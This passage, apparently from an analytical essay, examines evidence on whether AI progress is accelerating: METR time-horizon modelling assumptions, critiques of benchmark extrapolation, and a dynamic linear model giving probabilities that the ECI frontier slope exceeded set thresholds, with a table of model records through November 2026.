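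*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a METR post, reports that reasonable alternative models mostly stay within METR's published intervals. The choice of tasks has a much larger effect. Staying within those intervals supports the individual estimates more than a claim of acceleration, because the intervals are wide enough to contain several different trends.

METR (2026) notes that measuring human working times differently could change the time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. A factor of 1.25 applied equally to every task would shift the whole series by 0.32 doublings and leave the slope unchanged. But some measurement choices could affect long tasks more than short ones. For example, METR leaves out failed attempts, although a failed attempt can show that a task takes longer than the time spent on it. If people fail long tasks more often, counting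 those attempts would raise the recent horizons most and steepen the trend.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether these findings apply to ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolated. Benchmark scores may therefore be accelerating without a similar acceleration in practical usefulness.

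### What a dynamic linear model would change

A DLM would replace a yes-or-no threshold with a running probability. Estimates have repeatedly fallen just below a threshold of 2, such as Ho and colleagues' 1.95 and the 1.97 from Anthropic's private report. The threshold matters in practice because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy applies a special category when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. If METR's estimate of 1.9 is the middle of the distribution and its interval is taken at face value, the probability that the true ratio exceeds 2 is roughly 40%, which is more informative than reporting only that the ratio is below 2.

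The next table shows the probabilities, from the previous section's flexible filter, that the slope of the ECI frontier was above 14 points a year (Epoch's estimate for reasoning models), above 21 (1.5 times as fast) and above 28 (twice as fast).

| Latest record | Estimated slope | Above 14 | Above 21 | Above 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 8.1 | 11% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
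| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 13.5 | 46% | 6% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 15.9 | 64% | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 18.3 | 79% | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 17.5 | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 23.3 | 95% | 65% | 20% |

These figures give strong evidence of some acceleration but much weaker evidence that the pace doubled. They also show how the evidence built up over time, which a line fitted once to the whole record does not. The probability that the pace had risen by at least half reached 31% in April 2026, fell slightly in June and rose to 65% in November.

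But the probabilities depend heavily on how far the model allows the slope to drift. After Fable 5.2, the stiff filter, which allows little drift, estimates a slope of 15.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. It gives an 83% probability that the slope exceeds 14 and almost no chance that it exceeds 21. The record is too short to show which drift setting is right, so an analyst should publish the probabilities under several settings. The filter also leaves out errors shared by the scores, so even the flexible version may understate the uncertainty.

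More records at the present rate would not make the flexible estimate much more precise. Its standard deviation has stayed between 4.7 and 5.7 points a year since April 2025, because the assumed drift adds uncertainty about as fast as new scores remove it. Separate slopes for each company would deal with the change-of-leader problem, and a joint model could share information among them. But each company would still have few records, and the same errors in the index would affect all the slopes.

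A DLM cannot identify the cause of a change from the scores alone. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, which Lorica describes as a tentative estimate, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. In Cotra's rough consistency check, researchers would need to work about ten times as fast for AI alone to have doubled the pace, and Anthropic's staff informally report working about 12 times as fast. The calculation relies on a simple economic model and the staff are judging their own productivity, so the agreement is only weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

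gw suggests that the bend in OpenAI's pretraining loss could have occurred without AI speeding up the research. After struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, OpenAI may have solved the problem and then applied all the improvements accumulated in that time at once. That would produce a burst of progress followed by a return to a slower pace, whereas continuing help from AI could sustain the faster pace. Loss measurements from more new models could show whether the faster pace lasts, but explaining why would still require data on staff, computing power and the use of AI.
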